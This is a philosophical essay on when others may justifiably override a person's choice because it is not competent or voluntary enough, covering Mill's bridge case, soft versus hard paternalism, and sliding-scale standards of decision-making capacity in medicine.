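# Justified Paternalism Toward Incompetent Agents: When a Choice May Be Overridden to Restore Competence

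## What do paternalism and incompetence mean?

Friends who stop a drunk man from getting married or joining the army, for his own sake, are acting paternalistically. Paternalism is interference with someone's liberty or autonomy, without consent, for that person's own good. Philosophers have argued about it since John Stuart Mill attacked it in *On Liberty* (1859), mostly with sane and sober adults in mind. The drunk man raises the narrower question of whether others may override the choice of someone who cannot choose competently in order to make that person able to. The philosopher Peter Suber's *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2001), an essay about machines that rewrite their own programs, lists the drunk friend with warning labels on cigarette packs, disclosure paragraphs in loan contracts and compulsory schooling. These cases have less in common than the list suggests, and we need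 a few definitions to sort them.

### Paternalism and the harm principle

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines an act or omission as paternalistic towards someone if it meets three conditions. It interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will promote the person's welfare, interests, values or good.

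Suppose the drunk man, Martin, wants to go out, but his friends have locked the front door. They have interfered with him, and he has not consented. He is shouting at them, but Dworkin requires only that consent be absent, so the condition would also hold if Martin had fallen asleep and they had quietly cancelled the registrar. They are acting because they expect him to regret the wedding. If one of them is helping because she is jealous of the bride, her part is not paternalism, even though she interferes with him just as the others do.

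Interference is the hardest of the three to define. Dworkin gives the case of a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she limits his liberty. The same doubt arises if Martin's friends leave the door open and only refuse to lend him the taxi fare.

Mill's objection to paternalism rests on the harm principle, which holds that coercion can be justified only to prevent "harm to others". Suber's more exact version, in *Paternalism* (1999), adds that those others must not have consented to the harm. Dworkin points out in an earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, that the principle contains two claims. The first, which almost nobody disputes, is that protecting others is sometimes a good enough reason to coerce someone. The second is that the person's own good is never a good enough reason.

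Now suppose that Martin is an airline pilot, due to fly at six in the morning. His friends can justify locking him in while he is drunk without deciding what is good for him, because he would endanger passengers who have not agreed to fly with a drunk pilot. Suber uses the pilot example to distinguish the harm principle from paternalism. If Martin instead planned to fly his own small plane alone over empty country, he would endanger only himself, and anyone who stopped him would be doing it for his own good.

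Weddings and enlistments are harder to classify, because a drunken marriage may also harm the bride and a reluctant soldier may endanger his unit. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, discusses such mixed cases through the ban on drunk driving, which protects both the driver and everyone else on the road. Some philosophers respond by applying the word "paternalistic" to reasons instead of actions. This helps with Martin's case, because concern for the bride falls under the harm principle, while concern for Martin needs a separate justification.

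It also guards against avoiding the issue of paternalism by finding some harm to others in every case. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may leave other people with his hospital bills, and Dworkin reports that the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a helmet law on the ground that such riders might become public charges. He thought the reasoning very dubious. Suber points out that a state that shares the costs of self-harm could forbid fatty food on the same ground.

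### Soft and hard paternalism

Mill meant his rule for people with mature faculties, and Martin at midnight hardly has them. His friends could take either of two views, soft or hard paternalism. Soft paternalism is the view that others may override a self-regarding choice (one that concerns only the chooser and people who consent) only when it is not voluntary enough, or to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism is the view that others may sometimes override even a competent, informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's good.

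A choice is voluntary here to the degree that it is the agent's own, meaning informed, uncoerced and made with working faculties. Grill writes that voluntariness depends on, among other things, how well the agent reasons, how free the agent is from manipulation and inner compulsion, and how calm the agent is. Actions under heavy intoxication may be so involuntary, he writes, that one can doubt whether they are really the agent's own. A couple of glasses of wine would not have that effect on most people, so a soft paternalist has to decide how voluntary a choice must be to rule out interference.

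The standard illustration is Mill's man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version, he speaks only Japanese, so a bystander cannot warn him of the danger. A soft paternalist would seize him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist might keep hold. The two would treat Martin the same way at midnight but differ in the morning. If he wakes up sober and still wants to marry, the soft paternalist unlocks the door, while the hard paternalist may keep it locked if the marriage looks ruinous enough.

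Writers use the terms for these views inconsistently. Joel Feinberg, the philosopher most closely associated with the distinction, called the two views weak and strong in his article "Legal Paternalism" (1971). Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes the article's conclusion, which allows the state to prevent self-regarding harm only when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when a temporary intervention is needed. Feinberg later renamed the weak view soft paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses weak and strong for a different contrast, between interfering with people's means and interfering with their ends. Suppose Martin joins an infantry regiment while sober. If he joins in order to fly helicopters, a weak paternalist in this sense may stop him, because his means will defeat his end. If he joins because he thinks war glorious, only a strong paternalist may stop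 him. Some economists also use "soft" for any mild interference, but soft and hard remain the clearer pair for questions about voluntariness.

### Competence and its four abilities

Competence is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Lawyers and doctors often call it "capacity", and some use one word for judgments by courts and the other for those by clinicians. In *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (2007), the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum treats the two words as interchangeable because neither profession distinguishes them consistently.

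Jennifer Hawkins and Louis Charland write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* that medicine almost universally accepts that capacity is specific to a decision and a time. People used to think of it as something a person had or lacked for all decisions. In *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults Who May Lack Decisional Capacity*, Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026) tell researchers never to end a sentence with the word "capacity" and to write instead, for example, that a woman lacks capacity to consent to this trial. By that rule, "Martin is incompetent" is incomplete because it doesn't name the decision. At midnight he may be able to choose between the sofa and the spare bed but not to commit himself to four years in the army, though by noon he can probably do both.

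*Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), by Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, divides this ability into four related skills, drawn from the legal standards for consent to medical care. Other areas of law have their own tests, so applying these skills to weddings and recruiting offices goes beyond their original use, but they fit Martin well enough.

- **Understanding** is grasping the meaning of the relevant information. Doctors check it by asking patients to repeat the information in their own words. A recruiter tells Martin that the contract runs for four years and that he cannot resign. Martin, asked to say it back, replies that he will give it a go over the summer.

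- **Appreciation** is accepting that the information applies to oneself. Martin can recite that soldiers get shot, but he insists that bullets cannot hurt him. Hawkins and Charland describe a graver case, a confused woman who can repeat that her surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet and then talks about what she will do once they have healed.

- **Reasoning** is weighing the options and their consequences against what one wants. Martin says that nothing matters more to him than living near his daughter, and in the same breath asks for a posting overseas. When his friends point out the conflict, he cannot follow them.

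- **Expressing a choice** means being able to tell others what one has decided. Martin wants the army at ten past twelve, the wedding at a quarter past and the army again at half past. Appelbaum notes that frequent reversals of this kind, when a psychiatric or neurological condition causes them, may be a sign of incapacity. A patient with locked-in syndrome can fail here alone, with a clear mind and no way to signal.

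Most theorists hold that a competent person needs all four to some degree, but they dispute whether the four are enough. It is also hard to decide how much of each to require. Hawkins and Charland discuss a richer notion of appreciation, which includes the ability to imagine what the future would feel like. Psychologists have found that most people are bad at this, so requiring it would classify most people as incompetent.

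### Ignorance, coercion and bad judgement

A person can have all four abilities and still choose badly. Suppose that Martin, sober this time, signs the army contract without knowing how long it lasts. He is ignorant, and someone can fix that by telling him. Appelbaum wants examiners to make sure that patients have received the relevant information before anyone tests their competence, because a patient may fail to understand something only because nobody has explained it.

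Or suppose that Martin marries because the bride's brothers have threatened to break his legs. He understands the threat, knows that it applies to him and reasons well about it. He is competent even though his choice is not voluntary, and it is the brothers who need restraining. Suber lists ignorance, deception, duress and clouded faculties together as things that may spoil consent. That is reasonable for deciding whether to honour the consent, but deciding what to do next requires separating them, because they need different remedies. Martin needs information if he is ignorant or deceived, time to sober up if he is drunk, and protection from the brothers if he is threatened. English law distinguishes incapacity from the other problems. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, incapacity must come from an impairment of the mind or brain, according to *Shades of grey*, a review of capacity in people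 with alcohol-related brain damage.

Bad judgement is the hardest to keep separate from incompetence, because a foolish choice is often what makes people suspect incompetence. Appelbaum judges competence by how patients decide, since they have a right to make "unreasonable" choices. His example is a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot ulcer who refuses amputation, saying that she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. If she has the four abilities, the decision is hers. So if Martin wakes up sober, hears out his friends and marries anyway, their low opinion of the match is not evidence that he is incompetent.

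Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, whose view Hawkins and Charland report, disagree. They consider a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of fear, although it helped her before and nothing else has. Her refusal is consistent with what she now cares about most, but Culver and Gert would still call her incompetent, based on how most reasonable people would judge the choice. The case is troubling, but their test seems worse. It could allow others to stop sober Martin from marrying because most reasonable people would judge the marriage a bad choice, which would be hard paternalism presented as soft. Grill similarly argues that anyone who goes on calling a choice involuntary only because of its bad results, whatever the chooser's state of mind, is imposing an outside standard of reasonableness.

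### What each person lacks

The borrower in Suber's list may have a sound mind, but she does not know the true rate of interest, so the law requires the lender to print it. By Dworkin's conditions this is hardly paternalism towards her, since she can still take the loan. Dworkin says that one would have to stretch a point "beyond good sense" to find a loss of liberty in it. A legal ceiling on interest rates is different, because it prevents people from taking a loan they may want on those terms. Cigarette warnings are like the loan disclosure, at least for smokers who do not know the risk. Dworkin also describes smokers who know the risk but lack the willpower to stop, and others who know it but discount it because it is remote. The man at the bridge lacks information, as the borrower does, but the bystander has to restrain him physically to inform him.

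A child has not yet developed the abilities that competence requires. Dworkin says that children find it hard to put off a pleasure for long and that they lack some of the emotional and cognitive capacities needed for fully rational decisions. Strictly speaking, then, a school has to help children develop competence over years rather than restore it.

Martin has lost his abilities for a few hours and will have them again tomorrow without anyone's help, so his friends only need to keep him from doing something irreversible until then. Fever, lack of oxygen or sedation can put hospital patients in much the same position. Appelbaum advises doctors to look for the cause of the impairment and treat it before they turn to someone else for a decision, unless the case is too urgent to wait.

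Some patients have permanently lost the abilities that competence requires. Appelbaum reports that more than half of patients with mild-to-moderate dementia may have impaired competence to consent to treatment or research, and that incompetence is universal among those with more severe dementia. No amount of waiting will enable a patient in that condition to decide, so others have to make a substitute decision in the patient's place. Alcohol can also do lasting harm. *Shades of grey* reports that psychiatrists find patients with alcohol-related brain damage hard to assess, partly because good verbal skills can hide serious impairment. Such a patient may sound much more competent than Martin does at midnight, but waiting until morning will not help him.

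## Why does an incompetent choice have a weaker claim to respect?

Martin's friends would do wrong to lock him in at noon, when he is sober, but few people would blame them for doing it at midnight, when he is drunk. He tells them to open the door both times, so being drunk must weaken his claim to have his choice respected. Philosophers explain this in different ways. Some say the drunken choice is not really Martin's. Others appeal to what he would agree to if he were thinking clearly, or to the value of the abilities he has lost while drunk. Much of the debate goes back to the paragraph in which Mill introduced his example of the damaged bridge.

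### Mill's unsafe bridge

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill asks how far the authorities may go to prevent accidents. He says that if a public officer, or anyone else, sees someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn him, they may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". Mill argues that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and that the man does not desire to fall into the river.

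If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the officer should warn the walker and let him cross, because only the walker can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. But the officer may hold back a child, someone delirious, or someone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

The exception therefore applies to the risky bridge. If a bridge is certain to collapse, the officer may seize even a sane man, because the man doesn't know it will collapse and there is no time to warn him. If the bridge is only risky, whether the officer may use force depends on the walker's state of mind. Mill does not argue separately for this, but a reason follows from what he has just said. He defers to the walker because the walker is best placed to weigh his motive against the danger. A delirious man is not weighing anything, so that reason for deferring to him no longer applies.

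### Two reasons for stopping the walker

Suber points out that Mill's reason for seizing the man is less popular than his conclusion. Mill appeals to what later writers call the man's "real will", meaning what he would want if he knew the facts. Most of the students and colleagues who discussed the case with Suber gave a different reason. They would stop the man because he was risking severe and irrevocable harm without informed consent, and they would let him cross once he knew about the danger. Suber gives no numbers, and one philosophy teacher's students and colleagues are unlikely to be representative, but their reason is easier to defend than Mill's.

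It explains, for instance, why people who would seize the walker would leave alone an 85-year-old who refuses chemotherapy, another of Suber's examples. Both risk irrevocable harm, but the patient knows what she is refusing. Mill's reason also fails to show that the officer leaves the walker's liberty untouched. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, objects that people often want things without wanting their consequences, so a man can want to cross a bridge without wanting to fall off it. The officer therefore stops him from doing something he wants to do, which may be right but needs a justification.

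Suppose a widower has left his late wife's letters in a hut on the far bank. He has read the engineer's report and knows the bridge is rotten, but sets off anyway. He does not want to fall into the river any more than Mill's walker does, so Mill's reason, taken literally, would let the officer hold him too. Suber's students would let him go, because the officer has nothing left to tell him. A defender of Mill could reply that crossing is the widower's real will, since he already knows the facts. Both reasons would then let him cross, unless someone claimed to know his real will better than he does. His children may say that he has not been himself since the funeral, and that the father they know would never risk his life for a bundle of paper.

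Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* describes a medical case of this kind. A riding accident has paralysed Mr R. from the neck down, and a few days later he asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He has full decisional capacity, but two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death over life, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse the request because Mr R. is not thinking in terms of the values he has long lived by.

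Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism, because the intern corrects Mr R. by a standard drawn from Mr R.'s own values. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society considers his religion mistaken uses an external standard. Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify. The comparison seems right, but the intern would still be overruling a competent man who knows the facts, while claiming to do what he really wants. Suber's students could support only a delay to check whether shock had distorted the decision. Dworkin rejects real-will theories for adults on similar grounds. He sees nothing to gain from passing over "the real nature of the interferences with liberty that we impose on others".

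### Feinberg on whose choice it is

Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) offers a deeper reason why ignorance and incapacity matter. Arneson quotes the main steps of the argument in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Feinberg begins with a right of personal sovereignty. A person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", so he must decide what to do with it where the interests of others are not directly involved. This right protects the person's own choices. But someone who shakes poison over his dinner, thinking it is salt, has not chosen to poison himself. Feinberg describes nonvoluntary choices as "the genuine choices of no one at all" and says that they are as foreign to a person as the choices of other people. If so, stopping Martin at midnight is like stopping a stranger from dragging him to the altar, and it leaves his sovereignty intact.

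Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, notes that perfectly rational people can have desires that other perfectly rational people find unreasonable. The argument for respecting choices therefore covers foolish ones too, as long as they are voluntary enough. The more dangerous the choice, the more voluntary it must be.

Arneson thinks Feinberg exaggerates when he calls such choices nobody's. Arneson imagines a man who decides on impulse to race his car along a windy, foggy road. The decision is hasty and so not very voluntary, but it may be entirely in character, and the man may like being someone who does such things. If someone took his keys, he could complain with some justice that it was his life.

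Feinberg compares a person's authority over himself to a country's authority over its territory, and Arneson also uses this comparison against him. A country's sovereignty covers its mistakes, including policies based on plain errors of fact. Nobody thinks the United States may send troops into Mexico to stop the Mexican government from running its internal affairs on a false theory. If people are sovereign in the same way, others must leave a competent adult alone even when his choice is hasty or misinformed. Arneson calls this view hard antipaternalism. He does not hold it, but he thinks Feinberg dismissed it too quickly.

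Feinberg's argument survives these objections in a weaker form. Martin's wish to marry may well be his own, and he may have talked of little else for a year. But drink takes away his ability to check that wish against everything else he cares about, so his friends learn less from his choice about how he wants to live. That is a reason to give his choice less weight, but not to disregard it. Mexico is a poor comparison for him because its government's faculties are working, whereas he is more like a government whose ministers have been drugged. The walker decided to cross a bridge he thought was sound, not a rotten one, so the officer who stops him for a minute has not yet overruled any decision he has made.

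If a choice is not Martin's own, stopping it may not be paternalism. Feinberg preferred to call himself a soft antipaternalist, because he thought only hard paternalists truly favoured paternalism. Michael Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, reports a different test from the philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong. They hold that paternalists replace someone else's judgement with their own, and Quong adds that paternalists do so because they think badly of the other person's abilities. The officer need not be a paternalist by that test, since he may think the walker is sensible but uninformed. Martin's friends think badly of his judgement at midnight, so they are paternalists by that test, even if their motives are kind.

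Both the officer and the friends are acting paternalistically by the three conditions that Dworkin sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Anyone who locks a door on a shouting man owes him a justification, whether or not the act counts as paternalism. Cholbi argues that respect for rational agency requires some deference even towards people who are not using it with full competence. Martin's friends should therefore give up no more of that deference than they need to.

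### What rational people would agree to

Dworkin looks to consent to justify paternalism. Everyone knows that they are sometimes irrational, ignorant or overwrought, so he thinks it would be prudent for people to take out "social insurance policies" against such moments. No one literally agrees to such a policy, so the test is whether fully rational people would agree to let others restrain them in certain kinds of circumstances.

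He thinks they might agree to interference with decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. Learning chess would not qualify merely because it can take up years of a person's spare time. They might also agree to protection from decisions made under extreme pressure. For suicide, he suggests a compulsory waiting period, or a board made up of a psychologist and someone the applicant chooses. The board would have to talk to the applicant but could not forbid the act. He expects people to consent most readily to interference that preserves or improves their ability to consider and carry out their own decisions.

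Rational people would also want limits on paternalism, because they know that lawmakers can be ignorant, malicious or stupid. Dworkin therefore puts the burden of proof on the authorities and requires them to use the least restrictive method, even if it is expensive. He thinks it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one person to lose his liberty unjustly.

John Rawls makes a similar argument in section 39 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. Such people could not rule out that their own reason or will might fail, so they would accept some protection in case it did.

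The obvious difficulty with imagined consent is that nobody has agreed to anything. An insurance policy Martin would have bought does not bind him the way one he did buy would. Cholbi goes further in *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention*, arguing that if it would be rational to consent to an intervention, that is because the person already has reasons to accept it. Those reasons justify the intervention, and the imagined consent depends on them.

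It is also unclear who decides what rational people would accept. Dworkin discusses a man who knows the injury statistics and has ordinary plans for his life, but finds it too much bother to fasten his seat belt. Dworkin is inclined to call this weighing of risk against bother irrational, though he warns that a dispute about rationality may really be a dispute about values. The man has the facts, however, and may well have all four abilities that make up competence, so forcing him to wear the belt for his own good would be hard paternalism.

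His test works better in Martin's case, which doesn't require a theory of how much a wedding is worth. The friends can ask what Martin would have said at noon about getting married at midnight. They know him well enough to be fairly sure he would have told them to lock the door. Hypothetical consent is useful here as evidence of Martin's aims, even if it has no authority of its own.

### Cholbi on distorted reasoning

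Cholbi builds his account on those aims. In a broadly Kantian spirit, he holds that liberty matters because people use it to pursue ends they have rationally chosen. Others may never impose better ends on them, and may interfere only if they have a reasonable chance of stopping someone from acting on distorted reasoning in a way that would set back that person's own ends. Someone whose aim in life is to count blades of grass has the same protection as someone who wants to save the rainforests.

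Even then the interference may be wrong, because it has drawbacks of its own. Cholbi also holds that trivial wants don't justify interference. For example, nobody may take a woman's wallet in the morning to stop her buying coffee, even if the coffee would leave her unable to afford the salmon salad she wants for lunch.

Cholbi's account depends on distinguishing mistakes from distorted reasoning. Suppose Martin wants to live near his daughter, reads all the recruiting leaflets while sober and still picks a regiment that will send him abroad. Cholbi would let him make this mistake. If Martin picks the same regiment because he is too drunk to think, his reasoning is distorted and his friends may step in. Martin wants the same thing and makes the same error in both cases, but Cholbi treats them differently because ordinary mistakes are so common that a licence to prevent them would leave people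 very little room to run their own lives. People also care about choosing for reasons they themselves recognise, and distorted reasoning stops them from doing so.

Mill's walker doesn't fit neatly into either category. He is acting on a false belief, but Cholbi counts a false belief as a distortion only if it comes from a cognitive defect, a disorder or some other infirmity of reason. The walker just hasn't heard that the bridge is unsafe. Cholbi's later paper suggests a way to cover him. In it, Cholbi says that trying to persuade people with reasons is not usually paternalistic, because it engages their judgement instead of replacing it. The officer grabs the walker's coat so that he can try to persuade him this way.

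The later paper also helps explain why some interferences are worse than others. Cholbi imagines a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son not to drink. If he has already decided to abstain, she might hide a hard-drinking friend's call from him. That interferes only with how he carries out his own plan. If she lies to him about the dangers of alcohol, she is trying to change the plan itself, which Cholbi considers a greater intrusion. Martin's friends are closer to the first case if he has always said he wants a proper wedding with his daughter there, and closer to the second if they merely dislike the bride.

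An argument based on people's ends cannot justify intervening when someone no longer has any. Cholbi accepts that his principle does not permit others to stop a suicide that arises from what he calls suicidal nihilism. He thinks it could do so only with an added bias in favour of life, which would violate its neutrality. This conclusion is hard to accept about people in despair, but a soft paternalist can partly avoid it by asking whether the person is still able to make the decision, and by intervening long enough to find out. Cholbi (2025), in *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention*, also warns clinicians that such interventions achieve their aims less easily than people suppose, and urges them to prefer measures to which the patient consents.

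### Sudden jumps and young teenagers

Voluntariness comes in degrees, but Feinberg's argument requires a threshold above which a person's own good is no reason at all to stop her and below which it counts in full. Grill argues that the weight given to her good then jumps absurdly between nearly identical cases.

His example is a suicide that others could prevent. To illustrate, the reason to respect the woman's liberty might have a weight of 5 and the reason to save her life a weight of 10. If her choice falls just below the line, both reasons count, and the balance favors stopping her by 5. If it falls just above, only the reason to respect her liberty counts, and the balance is 5 against stopping her. Slightly more information could move her choice over the line and make a clearly right intervention clearly wrong. Feinberg's moving standard shifts this jump but does not remove it.

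Grill himself suggests the best reply, which is that the reason to protect someone could gradually count for less as her choice becomes more voluntary. In the simplest version, one multiplies the strength of the reason by the degree to which the choice falls short of fully voluntary. If the woman's choice is 40 per cent voluntary, the reason to save her life, which has a full strength of 10, counts for 6. This outweighs the opposing reason's 5, so others should stop her. If her choice is 60 per cent voluntary, the reason to save her counts for only 4, so they should not stop her.

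The sliding scale allows us to override even a highly voluntary choice if the stakes are high enough. A reason to interfere with a strength of 100 still counts for 10 when the choice is 90 per cent voluntary. A soft paternalist who adopts the scale will therefore override some choices that Feinberg might have protected. This drawback seems acceptable, because sensible friends also weigh the stakes when they let a tipsy man order a second pizza but stop him from signing a four-year commitment.

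Grill's other objection concerns people in their early teens. Adults sometimes coerce young teenagers for their own good, although these teenagers are fairly capable and care about running their own lives. Grill asks why a teenager's liberty does not defeat every appeal to the teenager's good, if an adult's liberty does so for the adult. He finds no difference in kind between teenagers and adults, since many adults are not fully autonomous either. Legal age cannot explain the different treatment, because a moral principle should help to decide where the law sets that age.

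The most consistent reply is to drop the idea that adulthood itself makes the moral difference. A thirteen-year-old who understands a decision as well as an adult has the same claim to make it, as far as competence is concerned. The law uses age limits because courts and officials cannot test everyone's competence before every decision, so it will sometimes treat her unfairly. Grill is also right that liberty still has value for people below the threshold of competence, including people with dementia. The sliding scale can allow for that too, because the reason to respect their liberty is still weighed against the reasons to intervene.

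Grill's own version of the bridge case is harder to answer. The walker is calm, intelligent and well informed, and has concluded that the bridge will hold. The bystanders have considered its durability more thoroughly and firmly believe it will not. A soft paternalist would stop her and explain. Suppose she listens, disagrees and wants to go on. Grill would keep hold of her, since otherwise she will probably die. The soft paternalist could say that such a serious error makes her choice involuntary, but then anyone with better information could detain anyone who disagreed, for as long as the disagreement lasted. It seems more honest to admit that on the soft view the bystanders must let her go, and that people will sometimes die as a result.

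### Does Feinberg's case against hard paternalism fail?

Arneson thinks losses of this kind defeat Feinberg's position. He calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right to be left alone even when the interference is slight and the good at stake is enormous. In *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005), the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau writes that Feinberg's case once convinced him too, but that he is now less sure, which makes him uneasy because his own instincts are strongly liberal.

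If Arneson is right, others may also override some competent choices. Competence would then matter less than Feinberg thought, though drunk Martin's claim would be no stronger than before. Arneson's main example is a young man called Tom, who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, perhaps because he has lost a job or a girlfriend, or because someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted from the animal shelter. Tom knows that he would get over it. He is self-indulgent and immature, but neither ill nor incompetent. Feinberg's principles seem to require others to let him die, and Feinberg openly accepted this sort of conclusion.

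In practice, nobody who met Tom could be sure that his choice was voluntary enough. Soft paternalism would allow them to restrain him while they found out, and Dworkin's waiting period would give the mood time to pass. But Arneson stipulates that Tom is competent, so neither response helps with his example. A soft paternalist has to either let Tom go or concede that the right to decide for oneself, though strong, is not absolute. Conceding this seems better, and competent choices would still have a much stronger claim to respect than incompetent ones.

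Arneson also asks who benefits when the state refuses to be paternalistic. Some people choose well, mostly through luck in their genes and upbringing, and seldom need protection from themselves. Those who choose badly tend to have worse lives already and would gain most from sensible restrictions. He suspects that antipaternalism is "an ideology of the good choosers". He acknowledges that soft paternalism would prevent some of their worst decisions, but it would still allow many bad choices because they are voluntary enough.

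This objection is serious, but the restrictions would help bad choosers only if lawmakers chose better for them, and Dworkin cites the history of American drug legislation as a reason to doubt that they would. Feinberg also worried that adults whom the state treats as children will become like children and lose the power of judgement. This psychological claim needs evidence. If it is true, hard paternalism could do the most damage to the people Arneson wants to protect, because they have the least practice in choosing well.

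## How is incompetence judged, and how sure must the judge be?

A soft paternalist may override a choice only when it is not voluntary enough, so someone has to decide how voluntary is enough and whether a particular person falls short. This judge may be a doctor, a court or a friend. If the standard is too high, the judge will overrule people who could have decided for themselves, and if it is too low, confused people will come to harm. Most writers on the subject think that a dangerous choice calls for more care than a harmless one. They disagree about whether the danger should only make the judge examine the choice more closely or should also raise the standard that the person has to meet.

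### Feinberg's variable standard

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg holds that the more serious, likely and irreversible a possible harm is, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to leave it alone. Suppose a woman with a mild fever wants to shave her head. Her hair will grow back, so the choice is probably voluntary enough. If she wants a tattoo on her scalp, her sister might fairly ask her to wait until the fever has gone. If she wants to sell her house to a stranger for a tenth of its value, her sister might hide the deeds. The woman's state of mind is the same in all three cases, but the harm a mistake could do is greater each time.

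Danger alone does not make a choice unreasonable. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, which reprints his 1971 article, Feinberg writes that a heart patient may reasonably go on working hard at the risk of a fatal attack because he hopes to achieve something important. Anyone judging such a risk must weigh the probability and seriousness of the harm against the probability and value of achieving the goal, and ask whether there is a safer way to achieve it. An outsider can often estimate the probabilities, but the goal's value depends on the patient.

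A strange choice can also be evidence about the chooser. Feinberg imagines a policeman who sees John Doe about to chop off his own hand with an axe. Hardly anyone in his right mind would do that, so the policeman may stop him by force. Doe may go ahead later only if a tribunal finds evidence that he is calm, competent and free. The tribunal decides only whether the choice is really Doe's, not whether it is wise. The stronger the initial presumption that the choice is not really his, the stricter the tribunal's standards of evidence should be.

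Feinberg also discusses a Mr Roe, who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe insists that the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a medical fact, and the state may protect him from his ignorance. If he wants the drug because it will injure him, the state may presume that he is disturbed until he convinces a panel otherwise. The case is hardest if Roe knows the danger and thinks the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg would let him take a slow risk like that of smoking, which many normal people accept. But if the drug gave an hour of mild euphoria followed by a painful death, Feinberg would again presume that Roe's choice was not voluntary.

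Feinberg uses the danger of a choice in two ways. The more dangerous the choice, the more voluntary it must be, and the danger also gives others a reason to doubt that the choice is voluntary at all. Doctors and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether medicine should use danger in both ways or only as a reason for doubt.

### The sliding scale of competence

In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed that the level of competence a patient needs should depend on what she decides. A minimal level is enough if others judge the balance of risks and benefits to be much better for her choice than for the alternatives, but she needs the highest level if they judge it to be much worse.

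The ethicist James Drane had already proposed a similar three-level scale. A patient who agrees to a safe and effective treatment only has to be aware of her situation. If the diagnosis is doubtful or the treatment somewhat dangerous, she must understand the options and be able to decide on that basis. If her choice threatens her life and looks irrational to both doctors and the public, she must also give reasons that connect the medical facts to her own values, and those reasons can't be purely private or idiosyncratic.

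An English court took a similar view in Re T, a case about refusing medical treatment: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." The idea is also popular with clinicians. Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications that argued for or against it in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (2022). They classed 22 as supporting a requirement for more ability when the risk is higher, 12 as supporting a requirement only for more evidence, and 7 as supporting neither. The count measures opinion among people who publish on the question, and Berens and Kim acknowledge that their sorting relied on judgement.

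The best argument for the scale is that no single standard seems to suit every decision. A standard strict enough for refusing a life-saving operation would disqualify many patients from choosing between two antibiotics, while one lenient enough for the antibiotics would let badly confused patients refuse the operation. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh, whom Berens and Kim quote, challenges critics of the scale to say where a fixed threshold would lie. He thinks nobody has plausibly located one without considering what is at stake.

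### Competent to accept but not to refuse

In *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, Jonathan Pugh (2024) uses a patient called Joe to illustrate the main objection. Joe needs a safe operation that may save him from an early cancer. Suppose he understands his situation moderately well. On the sliding scale, he may be competent if he agrees to the operation and incompetent if he refuses it. But to make either decision, he has to understand what will happen with and without the operation.

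Buchanan and Brock accepted this consequence openly. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, reply that it defeats the purpose of assessing competence, which is to find out whether the patient may decide either way. If Joe's doctors find him competent only when he agrees with them, they have not let him decide. Berens and Kim record related criticisms by the philosopher Mark Wicclair. Like Appelbaum, he wants doctors to judge how a patient decides, and he fears that those who favour paternalism will set the standards "arbitrarily and unattainably high". He also points out that a promise never to overrule competent patients means little if doctors can call a patient incompetent because her choice is risky.

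Culver and Gert also show that a patient's competence on such a scale can change while his mind stays the same. In one of their cases, a patient understands everything he has been told but refuses further tests because he is in no pain and would rather wait. Two doctors agree about what he understands and disagree only about his symptoms. The one who thinks they are harmless calls him competent, and the one who thinks they are dangerous calls him incompetent.

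Something like this happened in a case from *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists in three jurisdictions. One assessor found that a woman with anorexia nervosa and a swallowing disorder lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. The interviews suggest that the lower estimate of risk mattered, although a different assessor or other help may also have contributed.

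Defenders of the scale reply with analogies, such as Ian Wilks's mediocre acrobat, who is competent to walk a tightrope with a net but not without one. Pugh answers that being able to walk a tightrope includes being able to do it safely, whereas people can decide for themselves without deciding safely. Wicclair suggests that the scale also seems attractive because dangerous decisions are often complicated, and complicated decisions require more ability. But complexity would raise the standard equally for accepting and refusing the same operation.

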